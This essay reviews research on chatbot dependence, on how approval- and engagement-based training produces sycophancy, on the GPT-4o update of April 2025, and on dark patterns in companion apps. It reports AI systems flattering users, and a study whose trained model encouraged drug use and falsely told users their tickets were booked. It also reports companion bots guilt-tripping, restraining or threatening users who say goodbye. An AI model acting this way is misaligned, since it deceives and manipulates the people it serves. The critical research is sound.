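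Whether users are deceived is a separate question. Voinea, Register and colleagues think that most are playing a game of make-believe, as readers of novels do (*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, 2026). One woman with a chatbot partner compared the experience to reading romance books. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, is less sure. When Replika dropped erotic role-play, one user protested that the company "took away my best friend", which doesn't sound like make-believe. A user who believes that the bot loves them may be more likely to put it before human friends. But knowing that the relationship is fictional protects users only partly, since fiction can still affect people emotionally, as when they cry at films.

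### The chat interface

Replika is easy to criticize because its makers sell it as a friend. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) instead criticizes general assistants and argues that conversation is the wrong form for them.

Part of their argument is about practical dependence. Older tools left some of the thinking visible. A spreadsheet displays its formulas, and a search engine returns a list of sources for the user to compare. A chatbot typically gives one fluent answer without showing the intermediate steps. It often ends by offering choices about what to do next, which makes the user feel in control but doesn't suggest that the answer can be disputed. People who work this way every day get less practice at framing problems and weighing evidence, and may lose both the skill and the desire to do so. Some have little choice because their employers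 now expect them to use AI.

The other part concerns emotional dependence, which develops through what Ghosh and colleagues call "progressive conversational escalation". A student who opens a chatbot for help with homework may gradually start talking to it, in the same window, about a break-up. The chatbot's friendly, conversational style encourages people to confide in it in a way that software like a spreadsheet does not.

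This argument does at least include specific alternatives, such as tools built for a single task. But the harm it attributes to conversation may come from automation. Many people who own calculators can no longer do long division, even though calculators don't chat, while a chatbot can ask a student for a first attempt before giving any help. If so, the harm to skills depends more on whether the tool hands over finished work than on whether it talks. Automation is a weaker explanation for escalation, which depends on having one conversational partner for everything.

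### The argument from constant availability

People can rely on their friends only so much, mostly because friends sleep, get bored, lose patience and have troubles of their own. When a friend can't talk, a person asks someone else, waits until morning or copes alone, and may discover that they can. A chatbot never tires and needs nothing in return, so only the user's own restraint keeps the reliance from growing, and the user may have little restraint at the time.

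Voinea and colleagues similarly compare chatbots with other kinds of fiction. Novels have chapters and an ending, where the reader can stop and reflect. Most video games have levels or missions, although online worlds such as World of Warcraft carry on without the player. A conversation with a chatbot has no natural stopping point, and people can continue it on their phones at work or at dinner. Ghosh and colleagues add that people who get used to reliable affirmation without having to give anything in return may find it harder to keep up human friendships, which involve disagreements and obligations.

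Availability alone can't support the argument, because chatbots share it with nearly all software. The argument depends on chatbots offering an unlimited supply of something people want more of, such as sympathy. A friend without needs is one danger, and a chatbot that pretends to have needs is also one. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, describes chatbots programmed to seem needy, so that users feel obliged to check on them every day. These pretended needs give users another reason to come back, without limiting what they can ask the way a human friend's competing needs do.

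To reduce dependence, a company could close its app at midnight or cap the length of a session. But people who are lonely because of stigma, distance, disability or irregular working hours would lose the most if the app closed, and Ghosh and colleagues are especially worried about them.

### Replies to the critics

All these arguments include claims about cause and effect, most of which still need testing. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) presents its causal paths from a companion's traits to harm as speculation. Some replies to the critics also depend on facts that nobody has yet established. Other replies would defeat the case without any experiment if they succeeded.

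One reply is that dependence comes from the users, not the design, because lonely people seek out companions and anxious people seek reassurance. Stahl (2025), in *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT*, argues that the ethical problems lie in the relation between tool and user and in the social and economic setting around both, not in the tool or the user alone. Maeda and Quan-Haase likewise hold that chatbot design and users' motives "enable and constrain each other", and note that what people do with a tool may have little to do with its built-in features.

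This objection fails conceptually, because a design's built-in tendency to make users dependent was always a tendency for particular users in particular circumstances. It could still defeat the argument if it is factually correct. If the people who become dependent on a warm chatbot would have become just as dependent on a reserved one, then warmth has no tendency to make users dependent, however sad their stories are. Only a comparison of designs among similar users can settle this.

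**"Books, friends and therapists invite reliance too."** This is true, and it rebuts any argument that treats inviting reliance as a fault in itself. Critics then have to explain how chatbots differ, and they usually answer that each of the older cases has a limit. A book ends, a friend has needs, and a therapist ends the session on time and, if competent, works towards the client managing without therapy. Chatbots can be designed with or without similar limits.

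That answer is reasonable but doesn't show that the limits prevent dependence. People reread novels for comfort for decades, and some stay in therapy nearly as long. If chatbot users with session limits turned out to be just as dependent as those without, the comparison with books would support the companies much more strongly.

**"A language model has no fixed affordances."** A chair is much the same for everyone who sits on it, but the same chatbot can act as a tax adviser and later as a lover. Voinea and colleagues discuss the case of Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who instructed ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend Leo and chose his character herself. In a study by Monti and colleagues, Replika responded inconsistently. When one researcher pretended to slander a coworker on sick leave, the bot urged sympathy for the coworker, but when another praised blanket government surveillance, it agreed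 that the surveillance was comforting.

This reply is purely conceptual, and it is the weakest of them. A loaded die gives different results from throw to throw and still has a tendency. Chatbots also vary less than the reply implies. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study that asked models of different sizes, from several companies, for a metaphor about time, and all of them gave one of two answers. Several features that critics complain about, such as the messaging layout and round-the-clock access, don't depend on what the model writes. The reply is more useful as a warning about method. Testers need many conversations with many kinds of user, and a finding about Replika in 2023 may have little bearing on its successors.

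**"Some dependence is good."** People depend on glasses, insulin and their spouses. We would worry more about someone who felt no distress at being parted from a spouse than about someone who did. The ethics of care, which Monti and colleagues rely on, treats dependency as a normal part of human life, so their complaint must be that users depend on something that can't care for them. On Timms and Spurrett's account, dependence isn't bad in itself either. A slide rule is benign scaffolding even for a navigator who is lost without it, because it serves the navigator's interests.

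The critics should accept this. The number of dependent users doesn't show how many people are harmed, since one also has to know how their lives are going. Shevlin thinks that social chatbots can ease loneliness and help some people work through past traumas, and for a housebound user with no visitors, a nightly conversation may be the best option available. But unlike a spouse, a chatbot can be replaced overnight by a software update. Depending on one therefore leaves a person exposed to a company's commercial decisions, which is a drawback even when the conversations do them good.

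### Responsibility for a tendency nobody intended

Voinea and colleagues propose that people are morally responsible for harm their creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. By this standard, the makers of a chat assistant could be responsible if its design made harmful dependence more likely, even if they only wanted a pleasant product.

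They compare novelists, game developers and AI companies. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men who identified with its hero. Goethe could hardly have known how each reader would take the book, and he couldn't change the copies already sold. Game developers can do more. Riot Games, for example, used data on players' behaviour to detect abuse in League of Legends and step in automatically. AI companies have even more detailed information, because every conversation leaves a record, and they can change the product after release. They can predict that some users will become attached to a chatbot that remembers them and tells them it cares, even if they can't predict which ones.

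One objection is that the company controls less of a conversation than a novelist does of a novel, because the user co-writes it. That is true of any given sentence, but dependence builds up over months, and the company sets the starting personality, the limits and the reminders. Ghosh and colleagues warn of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest an accident is blamed for it. With a chatbot, that person is usually the user.

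The standard has limits. Voinea and colleagues concede that automated monitoring misreads sarcasm and context, and that some harms are unpredictable. Closer monitoring would also mean inspecting people's most private conversations more closely. But a company can't avoid responsibility by choosing not to monitor, because the standard is what a prudent maker *could* have foreseen.

A company that controls a chat assistant has a duty not to make new users dependent on it and a duty not to abandon those who already are. Replika's owner cut back erotic role-play in early 2023 after complaints that its bots were sexually harassing users. The change upset users, and in March the company partly reversed it by letting people who had signed up before February return to an earlier version. Whatever the company's motives, this arrangement distinguished between the two duties, whereas a single update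 for all users does not.

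## How training on approval and engagement shapes an assistant

An assistant can learn to flatter people even if nobody at the company wanted it to. A careful company could still foresee this, because preference training can turn people's slight tendency to choose flattering answers into a strong habit in the assistant.

### From people's choices to a trained assistant

Developers start from a model that can already answer messages. They use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a preference model, which gives every answer a score, or reward. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It turns the rewards of two answers, a and b, into the probability that a rater picks the first:

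P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so it is 50% when they are equal. Developers can work out the gap from the raters' choices, since a − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Developers then train the assistant to give answers with high rewards, but penalise it for moving too far from the starting model. They need the penalty because preference models are imperfect, and an assistant trained on reward alone may end up writing strange answers that happen to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal compromise between reward and penalty has a simple form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses to derive a shortcut for training:

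new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The smaller β is, the more the rewards count.

Suppose a user shares a mediocre poem, and the starting model is equally likely to call it moving or to point out that the last verse doesn't scan. If raters pick the flattering answer 58% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(3.2), or about 25. The trained assistant flatters about 96 times in 100, even though raters preferred the criticism 42% of the time.

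The exaggeration comes from the low value of β. If β were 1, the assistant would reproduce the raters' split of 58 to 42. The result also depends on the starting model: if it flattered in only 1 of 100 responses, the same training with β at 0.1 would raise the rate to about 20 in 100.

### What the example leaves out

The formula describes perfect training, but developers stop before reaching the ideal compromise, and a neural network can't adjust the probability of each answer separately. The calculation also assumes unlimited data and a single score per answer that explains all raters' choices, so it ignores lasting differences in their tastes. A real assistant also chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, which differ in flattery, accuracy, length and many other ways.

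*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, even in theory, flattery isn't always rewarded when most comparisons favour it. If raters mildly prefer agreement in most comparisons but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, the average reward can favour correcting the user.

The researchers also tested how often real preference models reward agreement. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, they generated 64 replies that gave in to the user and 64 that kept to the facts. Publicly available preference models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then picked the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, which is another way of optimising for reward. As the batches grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on those questions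 and rarer on the rest.

So training an assistant to maximise reward should make it more truthful on most questions of this kind and more sycophantic on a large minority of them. The result may be worse for questions about poems and quarrels, where raters have no answer key to check.

### Effects that take weeks

When a student asks for help with an essay, raters may well prefer a response that writes the introduction over one that asks what the student wants to argue. If getting finished introductions for a whole term leaves the student unable to start an essay alone, the ratings won't show it.

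*Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that ratings from single sessions favour whatever feels supportive at the time, often agreement and validation. It adds that retention goals and usage-based pricing encourage the same responses, and that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes. Enjoyment can also change over time, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues it declined over four weeks.

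Hiring more raters wouldn't solve this, because even perfectly recorded first impressions don't show how an answer affects someone over the following month. A developer would have to follow the same people for weeks and work out which of several hundred answers had helped or harmed them. Rewarding an assistant for delayed results is also technically hard. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that training became unstable when it was tried over as many as ten steps of a conversation.

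### Do raters prefer flattery?

The 58% in the example is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. The labels covered 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices, holding the others constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most influential features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

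The team also tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above an unexplained correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked the most persuasive sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts and the correction lacked an explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

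Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During this stage of Claude 2's training, the assistant increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must have contributed.

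Researchers at Meta have since studied whether raters favour undeserved agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in three collections of human choices. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two and 52% in the third.

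Much of that agreement was appropriate, since users are often right. The collections differed most when users were wrong. When someone made an unjustified moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. But even a small preference for agreement can matter. In the idealised calculation, with β at 0.1, Community Alignment's 52% would become about 73%.

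### When the users are the raters

Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations with a model. Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up, which costs almost nothing to collect. A user's conversation contains information about the person rating it, so training on this feedback can make the assistant behave differently with different users.

Williams and colleagues tested what could go wrong when an assistant is trained on user feedback. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged those urges. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, and users marked it down for admitting this. After a few rounds of training, the model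 encouraged the drug use and falsely told customers that their tickets were booked.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of the simulated users giving such feedback. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Some descriptions made these users easy to identify by portraying them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the researchers got similar results without those details.

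The models trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

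The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so. None of the simulated users rewarded dependence. But if an isolated person gave a thumbs-up whenever the assistant claimed to understand them better than their friends did, the same process could teach it to make that claim to people like them, and the average user's feedback would not reveal this.

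### Training for warmth

Companies also train assistants directly to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether such training changes more than the tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy and validation, keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, conspiracy theories and popular falsehoods.

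The warmer models made more mistakes than the original models. Their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across models and tasks, although the paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The difference grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when they expressed sadness.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of mathematics and, with one exception, general knowledge, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had weaker and less consistent effects.

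Warmth and sycophancy are different habits, but this common training method produces them together, possibly because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits from human text. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether better training, such as on the replies of skilled therapists, could produce an assistant that is both warm and honest. They tested accuracy, not attachment, so their results don't show whether warmth makes anyone dependent.

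Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar side effect when an AI judge replaces human raters. They had a model write marking guidelines for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The guideline for social harmony rewarded assistants for avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained one small model on each guideline and another on its opposite. The models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was small even though the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble. Training on values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

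Memory had a larger effect. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points when the researchers placed a short profile of the user before the question. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so an assistant can apparently have information about its user without becoming much more sycophantic. The profiles described invented users, and a real assistant's memory may be less complete.

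### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of its flattery. A journalist at Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on some ideas for an outline, and ChatGPT called them "a game-changer" and praised the writer's "great instincts". The journalist enjoyed this at first, then wondered whether ChatGPT would ever say if the ideas were second-rate.

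OpenAI published two accounts within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had been trying to improve the assistant's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail and acknowledges that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

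OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

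Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's usual automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly in its tone. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The company chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the model.

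By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a release.

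The episode fits the theory well. OpenAI added a reward based on immediate approval, the model became more agreeable, and a test that also relied on approval failed to catch the change. But OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The April update also can't have caused the earlier signs of trouble. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in March the company's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

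Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after OpenAI restored its previous version. OpenAI later announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, and reported that some were protesting because they found its successor cold. Their protests show a strong preference for GPT-4o, but people also protest the loss of products they don't depend on.

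### Engagement is a different target

A thumbs-up measures approval rather than engagement. The two often go together, but a user can approve of an answer that ends the conversation, or keep typing because the assistant hasn't answered their question.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors and fictional characters, has trained directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained a small reward model on the app's records to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a given reply. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. This made conversations up to 70% longer.

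The team also tested three reward models in a 30-day trial. The first predicted whether the user would keep chatting. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for another, which is closer to approval. The third combined the two. The figures below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
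|---|---|---|
| User carries on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Reward models that predicted whether users would continue the conversation produced the longest conversations, but those that predicted whether users would accept the reply led to twice as large an increase in returning users. The team also trained reward models on star ratings, the most explicit form of approval. Predicting whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, and at least three stars by about 10%. Predicting the top rating of four stars lengthened them by only about 1%, which is within the margin of error, so avoiding bad replies seems to matter more than getting top ratings.

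Companies that want people to come back may therefore do better by pleasing them than by prolonging each chat. This makes an engagement motive hard to detect from an assistant's behaviour, since users may return most to an assistant that lets them go promptly. The trial didn't measure loneliness, distress or dependence, so we can't tell whether the extra users who returned were enjoying themselves or struggling to stop. The chatbot was also primitive by current standards.

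Waiting time also affected use. Conversations became about 3% shorter when the team delayed each reply by one second, and 6% shorter with a delay of two seconds. A company could therefore reduce use slightly by slowing replies, without changing what the chatbot writes.

Developers now combine approval and engagement as training targets. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot that its developers set out to make more engaging. Its main reward comes from a preference model, with additional rewards from models that predict users' behaviour from records of real use. The developers gave behaviour the smaller role because they can control the quality of preference data, while usage records are noisy.

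### What OpenAI is known to aim for

The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. Neither of its accounts of the GPT-4o update lists return visits among the training rewards, but OpenAI does say that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns" as well as approval. A company can optimise for engagement without training on it if it builds many versions of a model and releases the one that people use most, much as Chai selected single replies for engagement.

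The New York Times investigation suggests that OpenAI had reason to do this. Khaleej Times' reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for that month's update. The product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, cared about these figures, although some researchers had at first questioned why usage should matter. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the investigation as saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model but was overruled. The New York Times describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going.

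A company can set a target for return visits without intending to make people dependent. People also return to an assistant because it gets their tax forms right, and nearly every software company counts its daily users. The target is more worrying when it conflicts with a safety improvement, as it seems to have done in October 2025. That month, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

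## Dark patterns found in chatbots, and what they do to users

A company with a target for daily users has a reason to make its product hard to leave. Websites have long used buttons and menus to steer people, for example with cookie notices that take one click to accept but several screens to refuse. Harry Brignull introduced the term "dark pattern" in 2010. It originally meant a website design intended to trick people into doing something potentially harmful to them that they might not otherwise do, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arunesh Mathur and colleagues later found thousands of examples on 11,000 shopping websites.

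In 2021 Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer defined a dark pattern as an interface that alters people's choices, or manipulates the information they get, in a way that benefits the designer at the users' expense, whether or not the designer intended it. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) use this definition to audit companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*. It will usually give the same result as an intent-based definition for a shopping website, because somebody has to decide where each button goes, but the results can differ for a chatbot because nobody writes most of its sentences.

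### When the pattern is a sentence

ChatGPT sometimes suggests a break to people who have been chatting for a long time. Joshi and colleagues point out that the pop-up has a large black button marked "keep chatting", while the option to stop is a line of small text that reads "This was helpful". This is a traditional dark pattern, but an odd one because it undermines a feature that encourages people to stop. Anyone can document it with a screenshot, and OpenAI could fix it by redesigning the buttons.

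Manipulative wording in a chatbot's replies is harder to document and fix than a manipulative page layout. A companion chatbot may beg one user to stay and give the next a friendly goodbye, and auditors have to judge tone as well as layout. To fix the wording, the company may have to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and neither is certain to work.

A chatbot's messages can also exploit users' good manners. Few people worry about being rude to a pop-up, but someone who says goodbye to a chatbot is already treating it like a person, and may feel obliged to answer if it objects to their leaving. The goodbye also shows that the user is about to leave, which gives the software a chance to try to keep them there.

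### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week.

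Most conversations therefore end without a goodbye, which limits how often a chatbot can object to one. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest. Keen users may be more polite, but any of the 60 expressions is also more likely to appear in a longer conversation.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, and say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the authors judged whether each reply was manipulative. The two nearly always agreed. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

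- Premature exit (34% of manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that leaving would hurt the companion.
- Emotional pressure to respond (20%) uses questions to push the user into answering.
- Fear of missing out (16%) hints at something worth staying for.
- Physical or coercive restraint (13%) treats the user as unable to leave without permission, for example by describing the companion grabbing their arm.
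- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means carrying on as if the user hadn't said it.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Across all 1,200 goodbyes, the rate was 31%.

All five apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or paid extras, so a profit motive alone can't explain why PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it trained its chatbots to prolong conversations. Its methods may have changed since it published that work in 2023, but the result suggests that a chatbot's behavior doesn't reliably show how the company trained it.

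Part of the difference may come from the characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A vampire who refuses to let a visitor leave is staying in character, and someone who chose the vampire may enjoy it. But users don't always know what they are choosing. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed a young woman whose Character.AI boyfriend was based on a character with a mental illness, from a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but when she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself. She has been afraid to try another AI relationship since.

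Flourish focuses on mental health and is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Its score of zero shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, so a friendly goodbye is a feasible design. But Flourish also differs from the other apps in purpose and business model, and the audit can't show which of its makers' decisions produced the result.

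### Do the manipulative replies work?

De Freitas and colleagues ran three online experiments, with more than 3,300 American adults in total, to test whether these replies keep people talking. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell chosen from a short list. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

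In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives their ratings.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
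| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The researchers report that it increased the number of messages people sent by up to 14 times. That figure is so large because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent very few messages, about one for every four people. The same reply kept people about 80 seconds longer.

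Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect each feeling explained. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". For all five tactics, anger helped explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick protest and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between replies because people rated their feelings after the extra chat, which could have changed how they remembered those feelings.

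The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the user repeated that they were leaving. When Jessie claimed to exist solely for the user, one person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About 43% of users answered politely, and 15% objected.

Many of the extra messages were therefore second goodbyes. Some of the effect may also have come from ordinary turn-taking, because Jessie's normal farewell closed the conversation while several of the manipulative ones invited a reply. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, might have kept people a little longer too. The experiment didn't include one, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation rather than from being asked a question.

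In the third experiment, 1,160 people talked with a chatbot for either five or 15 minutes, then received either the "one more thing" reply or an ordinary goodbye. The reply was equally effective at keeping people talking after both lengths of conversation. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged, which supports the researchers' view that enjoyment wasn't why people stayed.

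The clingy messages seem bad for the company that uses them. Messages that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the imaginary app, criticise it to others and think its maker deserved to be sued. Messages that used fear of missing out had none of these effects, although people rated them as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. A company that followed these results would drop the clingy messages and keep the ones that use fear of missing out. But participants were judging a few lines from an app they had never used, and real customers may be more or less forgiving.

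### Does staying longer mean dependence?

These experiments show that the chatbot's design tended to keep users in the conversation, but only for another minute or so. The researchers didn't measure whether people missed Jessie, returned the next day or became less able to cope alone.

The result with five-minute conversations is also evidence against interpreting the effect as emotional dependence. If a teaser works just as well on someone who has barely met Jessie, it doesn't need an emotional bond, and an unfinished sentence from a stranger might work too.

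The findings are more relevant to compulsive use, because participants had said they were leaving, and some replies delayed them without making the conversation more enjoyable. The delay is small on its own, since even five such replies a day would delay a user by less than seven minutes in total. It would matter much more if reopened conversations often lasted another hour, but the experiment's ten-minute limit made that impossible to observe.

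The experiment may also underestimate guilt. Participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and most people feel little guilt about disappointing someone they have just met. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites Replika users who described "guilt and shame" at deleting or neglecting a companion, and reports that some companions said they were hurt or frightened by the prospect. But people who find a companion clingy may leave for good, which would make them less dependent. De Freitas and colleagues list long-term exposure, effects on adolescents and psychological harm as questions for future research.

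### The Center for Democracy and Technology's taxonomy

Goodbyes are only one of the moments at which a chatbot can steer its user. Joshi and colleagues tried to cover the rest in their report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit organisation in Washington. They collected dark patterns that researchers had described in games, shops, social media and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. Their taxonomy has 37 patterns in five families:

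- Data and memory exploitation. A tester told Meta AI about a secret, and it promised not to "tell a soul", although companies' staff may read chat logs.
- Informationally misleading design. ChatGPT's break reminder belongs here because its buttons make staying easier than leaving.
- User autonomy compromised for engagement. ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a follow-up question or a suggested next step. ChatGPT has also used teasers, such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is".
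- False social and emotional connection. This family includes sycophancy, which general assistants share with companion apps, and pretending to have feelings or to have watched a film.
- Incentivised and coercive monetisation. ChatGPT counts down the messages a user has left with a better model and suggests an upgrade.

The taxonomy lists patterns to look for, and the authors give examples to illustrate them, not to show how common they are. They hadn't found some of the patterns in any chatbot, such as making users pay to avoid losing a companion's memories.

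Some of the examples are also unconvincing. When a user asked about furniture for a feng shui design, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the dimensions of the rooms. The paper classes this as prompting people to share more than they intended, though it acknowledges that such questions can help. A good furniture shop would ask the same thing. Calling the question a dark pattern would require evidence that the answer served the company more than the user.

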